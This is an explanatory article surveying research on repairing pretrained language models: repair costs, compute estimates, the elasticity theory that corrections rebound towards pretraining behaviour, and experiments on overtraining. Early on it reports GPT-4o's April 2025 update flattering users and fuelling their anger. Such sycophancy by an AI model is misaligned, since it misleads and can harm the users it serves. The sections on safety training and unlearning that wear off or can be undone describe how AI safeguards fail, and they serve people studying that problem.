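# How hard it is to correct a large pretrained language model: data breadth, model size and targeted editing

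## Pretraining, failures and what a repair costs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants and coding agents run on these models. The models learn their behaviour from enormous collections of text rather than having it programmed by hand, and people discover many of their errors only after training. Correcting an error at that stage can be trivial or very hard. Researchers have begun to measure how the difficulty depends on the amount and variety of the training text, the size of the model and when the correction is made.

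### How training works

Tokens are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a web collection of 16.2 billion words converted to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, an open model released in July 2024, equal more than 10 trillion words.

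The model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers. A layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, multiplies the list by large tables of stored numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and the "8B" in the name of Meta's model means it has 8 billion of them. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, but nothing in their layout links any of them to a particular fact.

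Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For each token of the training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, moves each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the average, and goes on to the next batch. The loss depends on how well the predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true, so learning to repeat a falsehood that occurs often in the data lowers the loss.

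Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Next came midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then training on long documents. Post-training turned the resulting base model into an assistant in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely; and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining volume. Fine-tuning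 also means, more generally, any further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset.

### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a wrong or outdated fact. Llama 3.1 8B's training data ends in December 2023, so its weights cannot contain the fact that Friedrich Merz became chancellor of Germany in 2025. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) uses this example to illustrate how editing research usually represents knowledge, as a triple of subject, relationship and object (Germany, chancellor, Friedrich Merz). Such failures are easy to test for because they have a definite right answer.

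Unwanted knowledge is harder to test for, because no finite list of questions can prove that a model lacks it. This knowledge is accurate, but the developer would prefer the model not to have it. Examples include instructions for a weapon and the contents of a copyrighted book. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a model to forget what it knew about Harry Potter. A later audit, which Iofinova and Alistarh recount, recovered much of that knowledge by asking less direct questions.

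An unwanted habit shows up across many topics, so there is no single statement to correct. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

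### The available repairs

A developer who wants to remove a known failure has roughly six options. From cheapest to dearest, they are:

1. An instruction in the prompt. The developer adds a sentence to the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. The coding prompt for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 told the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were plainly relevant, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* describes. OpenAI's first fix for the sycophantic GPT‑4o was likewise a new system message, which Willison (2025) compared with the old one. The weights stay as they were.
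2. Retrieval of outside text. Software searches a store of documents for passages that bear on the question and puts them in the prompt. To update a fact, someone updates a document.
3. An edit, meaning a small, direct change to the weights, or a small added module, aimed at one fact or behaviour.
4. Fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour that the developer wants.
5. Unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model lose a body of knowledge. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text and pushes the loss up.
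6. Retraining on changed data. The developer removes or adds documents and pretrains a new model from the start.

This ordering by cost is approximate. Unlearning is often a form of fine-tuning and may cost no more, and editing thousands of facts can cost more than a short fine-tuning run. The methods also differ in what they do, so a more expensive one isn't simply a more thorough version of a cheaper one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies the effect of model editing as behavioural suppression for the targeted facts, meaning that the model stops giving the old answer. That may be enough for a wrong fact but far too little for dangerous knowledge.

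Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did, also takes little effort, but it works only when the failure appeared after the last good version. It cannot fix anything the model learned in pretraining.

Retraining is sometimes infeasible. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) excuses providers from retraining or unlearning in certain cases if their models were on the market before August 2025. These include cases where information about the training data is missing or where retrieving it would place a disproportionate burden on the provider. The provider must disclose and justify each case.

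### Five parts of repair cost

Anyone who relies on the repaired model has five things to weigh about a repair, and the price of the computation is the easiest to state.

The first step in a repair is finding the cause, which can take months for a habit but only a glance at the data's cutoff date for an outdated fact. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1, which did not look alarming. After a bigger rise with GPT‑5.4, another internal analysis found a first link to the cause. ChatGPT mentioned the creatures especially often to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality.

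A repair also requires data and compute. Someone must write or collect the examples, run the training and evaluate the outcome.

Coverage is how far a repair reaches beyond the case that prompted it. Suppose an edit makes the model answer "Friedrich Merz" when a user asks who the chancellor of Germany is. With broad coverage, the model would also answer correctly when asked who heads the German government, what office Merz holds, or which party the chancellor belongs to. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separately score success on the edited prompt (reliability), on rewordings of it (generalisation), and on consequences such as aliases and reversed relations (portability).

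Side damage is harm to knowledge or abilities that the repair was not meant to change. Editing researchers check for it by measuring locality, which Ren and colleagues define as the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original. A wrong answer to an unrelated prompt therefore counts as a success if the edit leaves it unchanged. Locality also depends on which unrelated prompts the tester includes, so Ren and colleagues add tests of mathematical reasoning.

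The last part is durability, or how much further training the repair survives. Training usually continues after a correction. In the Olmo 3 sequence, a correction made during supervised fine-tuning would have to survive both preference training and reinforcement learning, each of which changes the weights again.

### The compute, worked through

To process one token, a model uses each of its weights in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass through N weights therefore takes about 2N operations. To find out how each weight should change, the training program also makes a backward pass through the layers, at about twice the cost, or 4N. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly put training at 6N operations per token. For D tokens the total is

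C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate omits the tables that turn tokens into numbers, along with a part of the computation that grows with passage length. Both omissions are small when a large model processes passages of moderate length. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, N counts only the weights in use. The European Commission lets providers use the same formula to estimate training compute for some large language models.

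Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, such as 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, seen once, would take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7, or about 4.8 × 10^17 operations. Pretraining therefore takes 1.5 million times as many operations as fine-tuning. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio would be the same for a model of any size trained on those amounts of text.

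Meta reports 1.46 million GPU-hours for training the model. At the same efficiency, the fine-tuning run would take about one. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, pretraining would cost $2.9 million and fine-tuning about $2. One per cent of the pretraining budget would pay for about 15,000 attempts at the repair. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two forward passes to the usual 6N, for a total of about 10N, which hardly changes the ratio.

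Developers prefer to repair a finished model rather than retrain it because they lose little if an attempt fails, and they keep the model they have already tested. Retraining produces a new model with its own failures, which someone has to find.

But the formula depends only on the number of tokens and the number of weights. A fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^17 operations whether it removes the failure, only keeps it from showing up on the test questions, or breaks something else. The formula also leaves out the search for a cause. The Commission's guidelines let providers exclude purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, from their training compute.

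Even as a measure of compute, the figure for a single run is too low, because a careful repair involves trying several settings. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage of their 32-billion-parameter model several times with different settings. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights) on 256 processors each, for 36 hours, and then spent about 12 hours on evaluation and related checks. Post-training took about 9 days, compared with about 47 days for the pretraining, midtraining and long-document stages, and its share of the time was much larger than its share of the tokens.

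### Breadth, volume and size

People often conflate four quantities when they say that a model is hard to correct because it is "big" or because it "read the whole internet". Model size is the number of parameters, and data volume is the number of training tokens. Tokens per parameter is data volume divided by model size. Data breadth is how many kinds of content the training text covers.

The models below, with parameter and token counts from *UberWeb* (2026), show how far the first three can come apart.

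| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 125 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 9,000 | 5.4 × 10^22 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | about 21,200 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

The two models at the top took nearly the same compute, but one saw 72 times as many tokens per parameter as the other. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites about 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. That figure comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which found that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter,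 more than 90 times that ratio. Developers go so far past the ratio because the base model keeps improving.

Any two of size, volume and tokens per parameter determine the third, so no experiment can change one of them alone. The two Qwen3 models were trained on the same volume of text, so the smaller one has far more tokens per parameter. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) instead fixes tokens per parameter, so its larger models were trained on more text. A claim that larger models are easier or harder to repair is incomplete unless it specifies whether the researcher held volume or tokens per parameter fixed.

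Breadth can vary independently of all three, at least in principle. Ettinger and colleagues released their full pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens and a sample of 157 billion, about one thirty-eighth of the volume. Web pages make up 76.1% of the full mix and 76.9% of the sample, and the shares of academic documents, code and mathematics are also close, so by this coarse measure the sample is as broad as the full mix.

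The reverse experiment, which holds volume fixed and changes only breadth, is rare. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares broad German web text with a narrower educational selection at a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens. A selection of 28 billion tokens has to repeat about 3.6 times to fill that budget, so quality and repetition change along with breadth. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) comes closer by comparing diverse and random selections of French text at matched sizes. The diverse selection gave better results on two tasks, but the advantage shrank and then vanished as the datasets grew. Both studies measure model performance, and neither attempts a repair. Most of the evidence relevant to repair comes from studies that vary volume, or that add or remove one kind of content, so it supports only cautious conclusions about breadth itself.

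### What each kind of study can show

A theory can explain why small corrections should be weak or short-lived, but its assumptions may not hold for real models. Experiments on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during one training run, show how the effect of a repair changes with the volume of training data. Other things also change during the run. For example, Springer and colleagues point out that the public checkpoints they used also differed in learning rate, so they trained small models from scratch to remove that difference. Comparisons across model sizes show whether a pattern persists as models grow, subject to the problem with tokens per parameter.

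Pretraining experiments, in which researchers train matched models on different data or make the correction at different stages, give the most direct evidence of cause. They are expensive, so the models are usually small. Tests of localisation and benchmarks of fact editing measure coverage and side damage closely, but mostly for single facts. The most precise measurements come from Iofinova and Alistarh, who use a 31-million-parameter model trained only on invented facts. The model trains in 24 hours and can be edited in minutes, and they can check exactly what else an edit changed, though they acknowledge that the setup is less realistic. Experiments on beliefs and behaviour test whether dispositions can be corrected, but a right answer is harder to define for these. Reports on deployed systems describe real failures and the search for their causes, but seldom compare the repaired model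 with an unrepaired copy.

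## A theory of why large pretraining sets outweigh small corrections

Post-training uses a small fraction of the text that pretraining does, and repairing a single failure uses far less again. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this imbalance makes corrections fragile. They study alignment, the part of post-training that brings a model's behaviour into line with what its developers want. They propose that further training tends to move an aligned model back towards what it learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They use the term to cover both resistance, in which a pretrained model keeps its original behaviour during a correction, and rebound, in which a corrected model returns to that behaviour under opposing training, and returns faster the more thorough the correction was.

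### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding stores each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is the training loss in different units, so a model with a lower loss compresses the text into a smaller file. Ji and colleagues use this equivalence to replace a hard question about training with an easier one about how well a single code can compress several datasets together.

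Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree, and they make every token a 0 or a 1 to keep the mathematics simple. Each path from the root to an end point spells out a possible response. The weight of the end point is that response's probability, and the weight of a branch is the sum of the end-point weights beneath it. A perfect model would represent every weight, but a real model has a limited number of parameters, so they cut the tree at a depth d and assume that d grows with model size. The code then gives short labels to likely responses and long labels to unlikely ones. It splits any response longer than d into pieces and handles each piece separately, which discards the connections between them.

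When a model learns from several datasets, each branch's weight in the combined tree is the average of its weights in the separate trees, weighted by dataset size. Suppose a branch has a weight of 10% in a pretraining set and 90% in a correction set, and the pretraining set is 300,000 times as large. Its combined weight is (300,000 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 300,001, or 10.0003%.

The compression rate of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length. Some datasets are harder to compress than others with any code, so Ji and colleagues normalise the rate by subtracting log M, the length needed to encode one of M equally likely responses. M is the number of end points in the dataset's cut tree. The normalised rate compares the code with one that treats all responses as equally likely, and a lower value means a better fit.

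### The theorem

The theorem concerns a pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set, and a disturbance, meaning later fine-tuning data that is smaller still. Let k be the size of the pretraining set divided by that of the alignment set, and l the size of the disturbance divided by that of the alignment set. Write γₚ for the normalised rate on the pretraining set and γₐ for the rate on the alignment set. As the disturbance grows,

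dγₐ/dl = Θ(−k × dγₚ/dl), with dγₐ/dl > 0 and dγₚ/dl < 0.

The symbol Θ means "of the same order as", so the equality holds up to a constant factor. The fit to the pretraining set gets very slightly better, and the fit to the alignment set gets worse by about k times as much.

The project page from Peking University gives the theorem in this form. In an earlier version of the paper, the fit to both datasets got worse, again at rates inversely related to size. But that version defined the normalised rate as log M minus the compression rate, which has the wrong sign for a worsening fit because a rising value would mean better compression.

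Training on something new can improve the fit to old data because of what the datasets are assumed to contain. The pretraining set consists of three equal parts, the alignment data resemble the second part, and the disturbance resembles the third. If the pretraining set has 300 units of text, 100 of each kind, a correction of 1 unit raises the second kind's share from 33.333% to 33.555% and pushes the third kind's share below a third. A disturbance of 0.1 units of the third kind then lowers the second kind's share to 33.544% and raises the third kind's share, which brings the overall mix slightly closer to the pretraining mix.

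### The springs and a worked ratio

Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, and the stiffer one stretches less:

F = k₁ × Δl₁ = k₂ × Δl₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are now the stiffnesses and Δl₁ and Δl₂ the extensions. Dataset size takes the place of stiffness. The extension becomes the change in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's output and the dataset. Both springs get longer, whereas in the theorem one fit improves as the other worsens, so the analogy holds only for the size of the changes.

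For a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and corrected with 10 million, k is 300,000. If later training worsened the fit to the correction by 0.3 per token, the fit to the pretraining text would improve by roughly 0.000001.

The theorem relates two changes in fit but does not give the size of either, so the ratio of 300,000 does not mean that the old failure is 300,000 times as likely as the corrected behaviour, or that a lasting repair needs 300,000 times as much data. Behaviour also does not change in proportion to fit, since a small shift in probability can change which answer is most likely, while a large one may alter only the wording. And k includes all the pretraining text, most of which is unrelated to any particular failure. If only 30 million of the 3 trillion tokens conflict with the correction, the ratio for the relevant text is 3 to 1.

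### Tests on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and TinyLlama

Ji and colleagues tested for resistance by checking whether a partly corrected model moves backwards more easily than forwards. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, covering general instructions, truthful answers and safe dialogue, and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They had each checkpoint answer a set of new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backwards), and compared the training losses. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons. For the first two checkpoints of Llama 2 7B on general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 going backwards and 0.202 going forwards.

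All 27 gaps are in the same direction, but many are tiny. The median is 0.016, ten are below 0.01, and the smallest is 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721, for Llama 2 7B on truthful answers). The table of losses has no error ranges. The two directions also use answers written by different checkpoints, so a lower backward loss could simply mean that the earlier checkpoint wrote more predictable answers.

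The rebound test used two tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and answering safely in dialogue. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of the desired behaviour, then measured how the score changed after training on 100 to 2,000 opposing examples. Models that had seen more of the desired behaviour started with better scores, which fell faster and then levelled off. They attribute the fast phase to rebound and the slow phase to resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretraining distribution. On film reviews, they found the same pattern when the opposing stage used preference training, and when the negative reviews came before the positive ones.

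A faster fall from a higher start has a simpler explanation. If two models approach the same score under the same training data, the one that starts higher has further to fall and will usually fall faster at first, whatever determines that score. The theorem also doesn't cover some combinations, because it requires the disturbance to be much smaller than the correction. With 1,000 examples of the desired behaviour and 2,000 of its opposite, the disturbance is twice as large as the correction.

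Ji and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In larger models, the early decline was faster and the later decline was slower. They also found rebound in a Qwen model of 72 billion parameters. Because they used released models, they could not control the training volume or the tokens per parameter. The theorem also has no term for model size, which enters the theory only through the depth of the tree. The trend is therefore better treated as a separate observation than as a confirmed prediction.

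The comparison of pretraining volume used checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. With more pretraining, the decline was again faster early on and slower later. Checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend on film reviews. These tests measured how quickly a correction wears off. Catastrophic overtraining is a different effect, in which extra pretraining leaves a model worse after fine-tuning.

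### Where the theory departs from real training

The theorem differs most from practice in describing a code fitted to pretraining text, alignment data and disturbance all at once, while real training uses them in order. In a pool of 3 trillion tokens, a correction of 10 million makes up 0.0003% and would hardly alter any prediction. Yet a few thousand film reviews were enough to change the tone of the models that Ji and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning has this effect because the model is trained on the correction last and on its own, so every step moves the weights towards fitting it. The effect also depends on the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, which the theorem leaves out.

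The pooled model also supports the volume result less strongly than it first appears to. If the pretraining set in the example with three kinds of text is doubled to 600 units, the same disturbance lowers the second kind's share by 0.006 percentage points, compared with 0.011 before. The correction therefore erodes about half as fast, even though the ratio k has doubled. The same is true of the proof in the earlier version of the paper, where the rate of change for the smaller dataset falls roughly as 1/k. Ji and colleagues describe the TinyLlama result as consistent with their theorem, but the theorem fixes only the ratio between the two changes and doesn't imply that a larger pretraining set makes the correction erode faster.

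The proof in the earlier version also assumes that every dataset follows a Pareto distribution with the same parameters. In such a distribution, a few responses have very high weight and most have very little. Heavy-tailed distributions are common in language, so the general shape is plausible. It is much less plausible that all datasets share the same parameters, since a safety dataset full of similar refusals is far more concentrated than a crawl of the web.

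The theory barely addresses data breadth. The ratio k counts tokens, so repeating every pretraining document would double it without adding anything new. The experiments don't isolate breadth either, since TinyLlama's checkpoints vary only the volume of data within one training run, and no test compares broad pretraining text with narrow text at a fixed volume. The evidence for elasticity therefore concerns the amount of pretraining data and leaves open whether its variety matters.

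### Tests by other researchers

Later training can weaken a correction without opposing it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions, using 3,000 examples each time. They chose examples with the largest gradients, which would move the weights most, examples with mid-range gradients, or random examples. They then measured each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its pretrained and aligned versions.

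| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Middle gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Middle gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, the examples with the largest gradients left the output nearer to the pretrained version and further from the aligned one, as elasticity would predict. Random selections fell in between. But a theory based only on token counts cannot explain why equal numbers of examples had such different effects. The examples with large gradients tended to be tasks with short answers, so the most damaging selection may well have contained the fewest tokens.

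Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples push the weights in the direction of the pretrained model. They found correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer between the size of an example's gradient and its alignment with that direction, but none in the middle layers. They call this support preliminary.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) replicated the effect more directly in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, running each experiment three times on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. Models trained towards safe answers returned quickly to their baseline under opposing training, however long the safety training had lasted. Similarly, models trained to give harmful or incorrect advice lost most of that behaviour within a few steps of training on good advice. Rebound can therefore undo a repair when the unwanted behaviour came from pretraining, and help one when it came from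 later fine-tuning.

Their explanation differs from that of Ji and colleagues. They define an alignment score, the probability that the model's answer meets some chosen standard, and work out how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. The change depends on a driving force, set by how the new data relate to the model's acceptable and unacceptable answers, and a rebound force, set by the model's current output. In the simplest case, which ignores similarities between tokens, the rebound force is

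−π⁺ × Σ(p⁺)² + π⁻ × Σ(p⁻)².

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of an acceptable and an unacceptable answer, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of each possible next token within those two groups. The sums are large when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Suppose that 90% of answers are acceptable and always begin with the same token, while the unacceptable ones are spread evenly over ten tokens. The force on the first token is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If the acceptable answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is −0.08. A narrow correction should therefore be less stable than a varied one.

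Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers to the same prompts. The narrowest repeated one refusal, the next used ten stock refusals, the third used ordinary safe answers, and the broadest contained those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets started at the same level of safety but lost it faster during later training, even when that training used general instructions unrelated to safety. The experiment varied the breadth of the correction rather than of the pretraining data, but developers can act on the result because a correction is much easier to diversify than a pretraining set.

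The formula for the rebound force contains no term for the volume of pretraining text, and Huang and colleagues do not apply their theory to pretraining itself. Two accounts therefore fit a quick return to baseline, and only one of them depends on the ratio of dataset sizes. Their theory assumes that the way one training example affects others stays fairly stable, which may not hold in long or very large fine-tuning runs. They could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, and they present the experiments as a check that behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

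### A trace that remains after behaviour returns

If a corrected model simply returned to its original state, no trace of the correction should remain once its behaviour was back at the old level. Huang and colleagues tested this on models whose scores had returned to baseline. They required a match within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews, and within three points for harmful advice, where they had only 44 test prompts. They then measured the average log-probability that each model assigned to the text from its first fine-tuning stage. The table shows one of the three runs on Gemma 2 2B. Values closer to zero mean that the model assigned the text a higher probability.

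| Text of the first stage | Original model | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.038 | −2.921 | −2.915 | −2.910 | −2.903 |
| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
| Harmful or incorrect advice | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |

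None of the models returned to the original value. After 1,024 steps of training on safe answers, the model's behaviour had fully returned to baseline, but it still gave each token of those answers about 40% more probability, on average, than the original model did. In the first three rows, longer training in the first stage left a larger difference from the original model. The figures for harmful advice are noisier but always above the original.

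The first stage explains only part of the gap from the original model. Both stages of the film experiment used film reviews, and training on any reviews, positive or negative, would probably make the text more likely. The increase in likelihood as the first stage gets longer is better evidence of that stage's effect. This increase is substantial for safe answers, from −1.152 to −1.041, but much smaller for positive reviews, from −2.893 to −2.874.

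Reversion alone cannot explain that dependence on history. Elasticity describes a model's movement back towards the pretraining distribution, and two models that had fully returned to it would be the same, however far each had moved away. These models matched in behaviour but still differed in log-probability, which is closely related to the compression rate that Ji and colleagues use. Huang and colleagues consider their result compatible with elasticity but say that something more is needed to explain it.

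They suggest that a model's score and the details of its answers can change separately. A model might give safe answers half the time before a correction, nearly always after it, and half the time again after opposing training. Its safe answers may still favour the phrasing it learned from the correction, but a score that only counts safe answers won't show this.

The trace also affects later training. When Huang and colleagues retrained the matched models on the first-stage data, those with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster, and this held for safe answers, film reviews and harmful advice. A lost correction may therefore take less training to restore than it took to make. But models that had learned to give harmful advice, and had then returned to their baseline through training on good advice, also resumed giving it within a few steps of being trained on it again.

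## Experiments on whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to change

To test whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to correct, researchers fine-tune several checkpoints from one pretraining run in the same way. They then compare how well the checkpoints learned the intended behaviour and how much side damage the fine-tuning caused, meaning a decline in abilities it should leave alone, such as common-sense reasoning.

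The checkpoints differ in how much text the model has processed, but not in the kinds of text the developers chose, so the design tests data volume, along with tokens per parameter, but does not test data breadth. The researchers measure the model immediately after the correction, unlike in the tests of elasticity.

### OLMo-1B at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

Springer and colleagues ran this experiment on three open models: OLMo-1B, an early Allen Institute for AI model with about 1 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-7B and LLM360 Amber, which have 7 billion each. For OLMo-1B, they took six checkpoints from between 0.04 and 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, which has 180,000 instructions with preferred answers, and on 200,000 examples from another instruction dataset, TULU. They tried seven learning rates per checkpoint and kept the one that gave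 the best instruction-following score.

The base model improved throughout the run, but the fine-tuned model did not. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one from 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, and lower on two tests of common sense. Overall it did about as well as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, which had half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, and they say it begins at about 2.5 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B.

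"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a drop of two or three per cent. Only one of the six checkpoints was trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens, so the evidence for a decline in this model is a single point, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. The AlpacaEval figure is also hard to compare with published scores, because the researchers compared the model with another fine-tuned copy of itself. The usual opponent, GPT-4, would have beaten a model this small almost every time.

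The damage also depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, later checkpoints learned the new skill at least as well as earlier checkpoints did, but they lost more of their old abilities. On one common-sense test, the loss outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, but the test may have been too short to reveal one. The model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter by then, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. If this ratio determines when decline begins, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that point at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alternatively, larger models may resist overtraining.

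*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests whether a tiny disturbance during fine-tuning sends the model towards a different solution. Longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable in checkpoints of OLMo and of MultiBERT, an older language model. It made fine-tuning more stable in small image models, so longer training does not always make a model more fragile.

### Small models trained from scratch

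Springer and colleagues wanted to rule out the public checkpoints' differing learning rates as the explanation, so they pretrained their own models and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The models had 15, 30 and 90 million parameters and were trained on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text. The 30-million-parameter model, which they examined most closely, reached more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. They measured retained knowledge by perplexity on web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

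Their simplest test involved no fine-tuning. They added Gaussian noise to every weight, using the same amount for every token budget, and measured how much the perplexity rose. It rose more for models with more pretraining, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. The noisy model's perplexity is the base model's perplexity plus this rise. Early in pretraining, the base model's perplexity falls faster than the rise grows, so the noisy model improves. Later, the rise grows faster and the noisy model gets worse. Its perplexity plotted against pretraining tokens therefore forms a U, and the bottom of the U comes earlier with more noise.

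Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. With a fixed learning rate, the rise in web-text perplexity grew with every increase in pretraining, on tasks that included mathematics, code and sentiment classification. How far fine-tuning moved the weights depended on the learning rate and hardly on the length of pretraining, so the same amount of movement did more harm to models that had been pretrained for longer.

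In practice, a developer would tune the learning rate for each model. When Springer and colleagues used the best rate for the new task, web-text perplexity still eventually got worse as pretraining got longer on four of the six tasks they highlight, and performance on the new task got worse on two. A lower rate could delay the damage, but the model then learned the task less well. Whether overtraining appears therefore depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls fast enough, both perplexity and task performance keep improving.

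### A model that learns one feature at a time

Springer and colleagues also found the effect in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network is the product of two d × d weight matrices, and it is trained to reproduce a target made of d independent features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. When such a network starts with very small weights, it learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Its weights for each feature stay close to zero until it learns that feature.

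Suppose someone adds noise of standard deviation γ to every weight. Learning the nth feature removes an error of σₙ² from the loss. But each table multiplies the noise in the other, so the larger weights that represent the new feature also amplify the noise, which adds an error of 2dγ²σₙ. In the idealised case, learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the term 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 changes the loss by (0.5 − 2) × 2, or −3, which is a large improvement. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 changes it by (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.2, or +0.06. Since the network learns the strong features first, the noisy network improves until it reaches features weaker than 0.5 and then gets steadily worse.

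Fine-tuning has a similar effect when the new task needs the same features at different strengths. It moves each feature the network has learned to its new strength, and performance on the old task worsens by the square of the difference. A feature the network has not learned stays at zero, so fine-tuning cannot damage it. If fine-tuning runs to completion, learning one more feature during pretraining makes the network worse at the old task whenever the new task needs that feature at more than twice its old strength. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays the decline, but again makes the network somewhat worse at the new task.

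Language models are not linear, so this calculation shows one way overtraining can arise but does not establish that it arises this way in OLMo-1B. The calculation also shows that the damage depends on a mismatch between the correction and the pretraining task, since fine-tuning would do no harm if both needed every feature at the same strength.

### Sharpness and the distance moved

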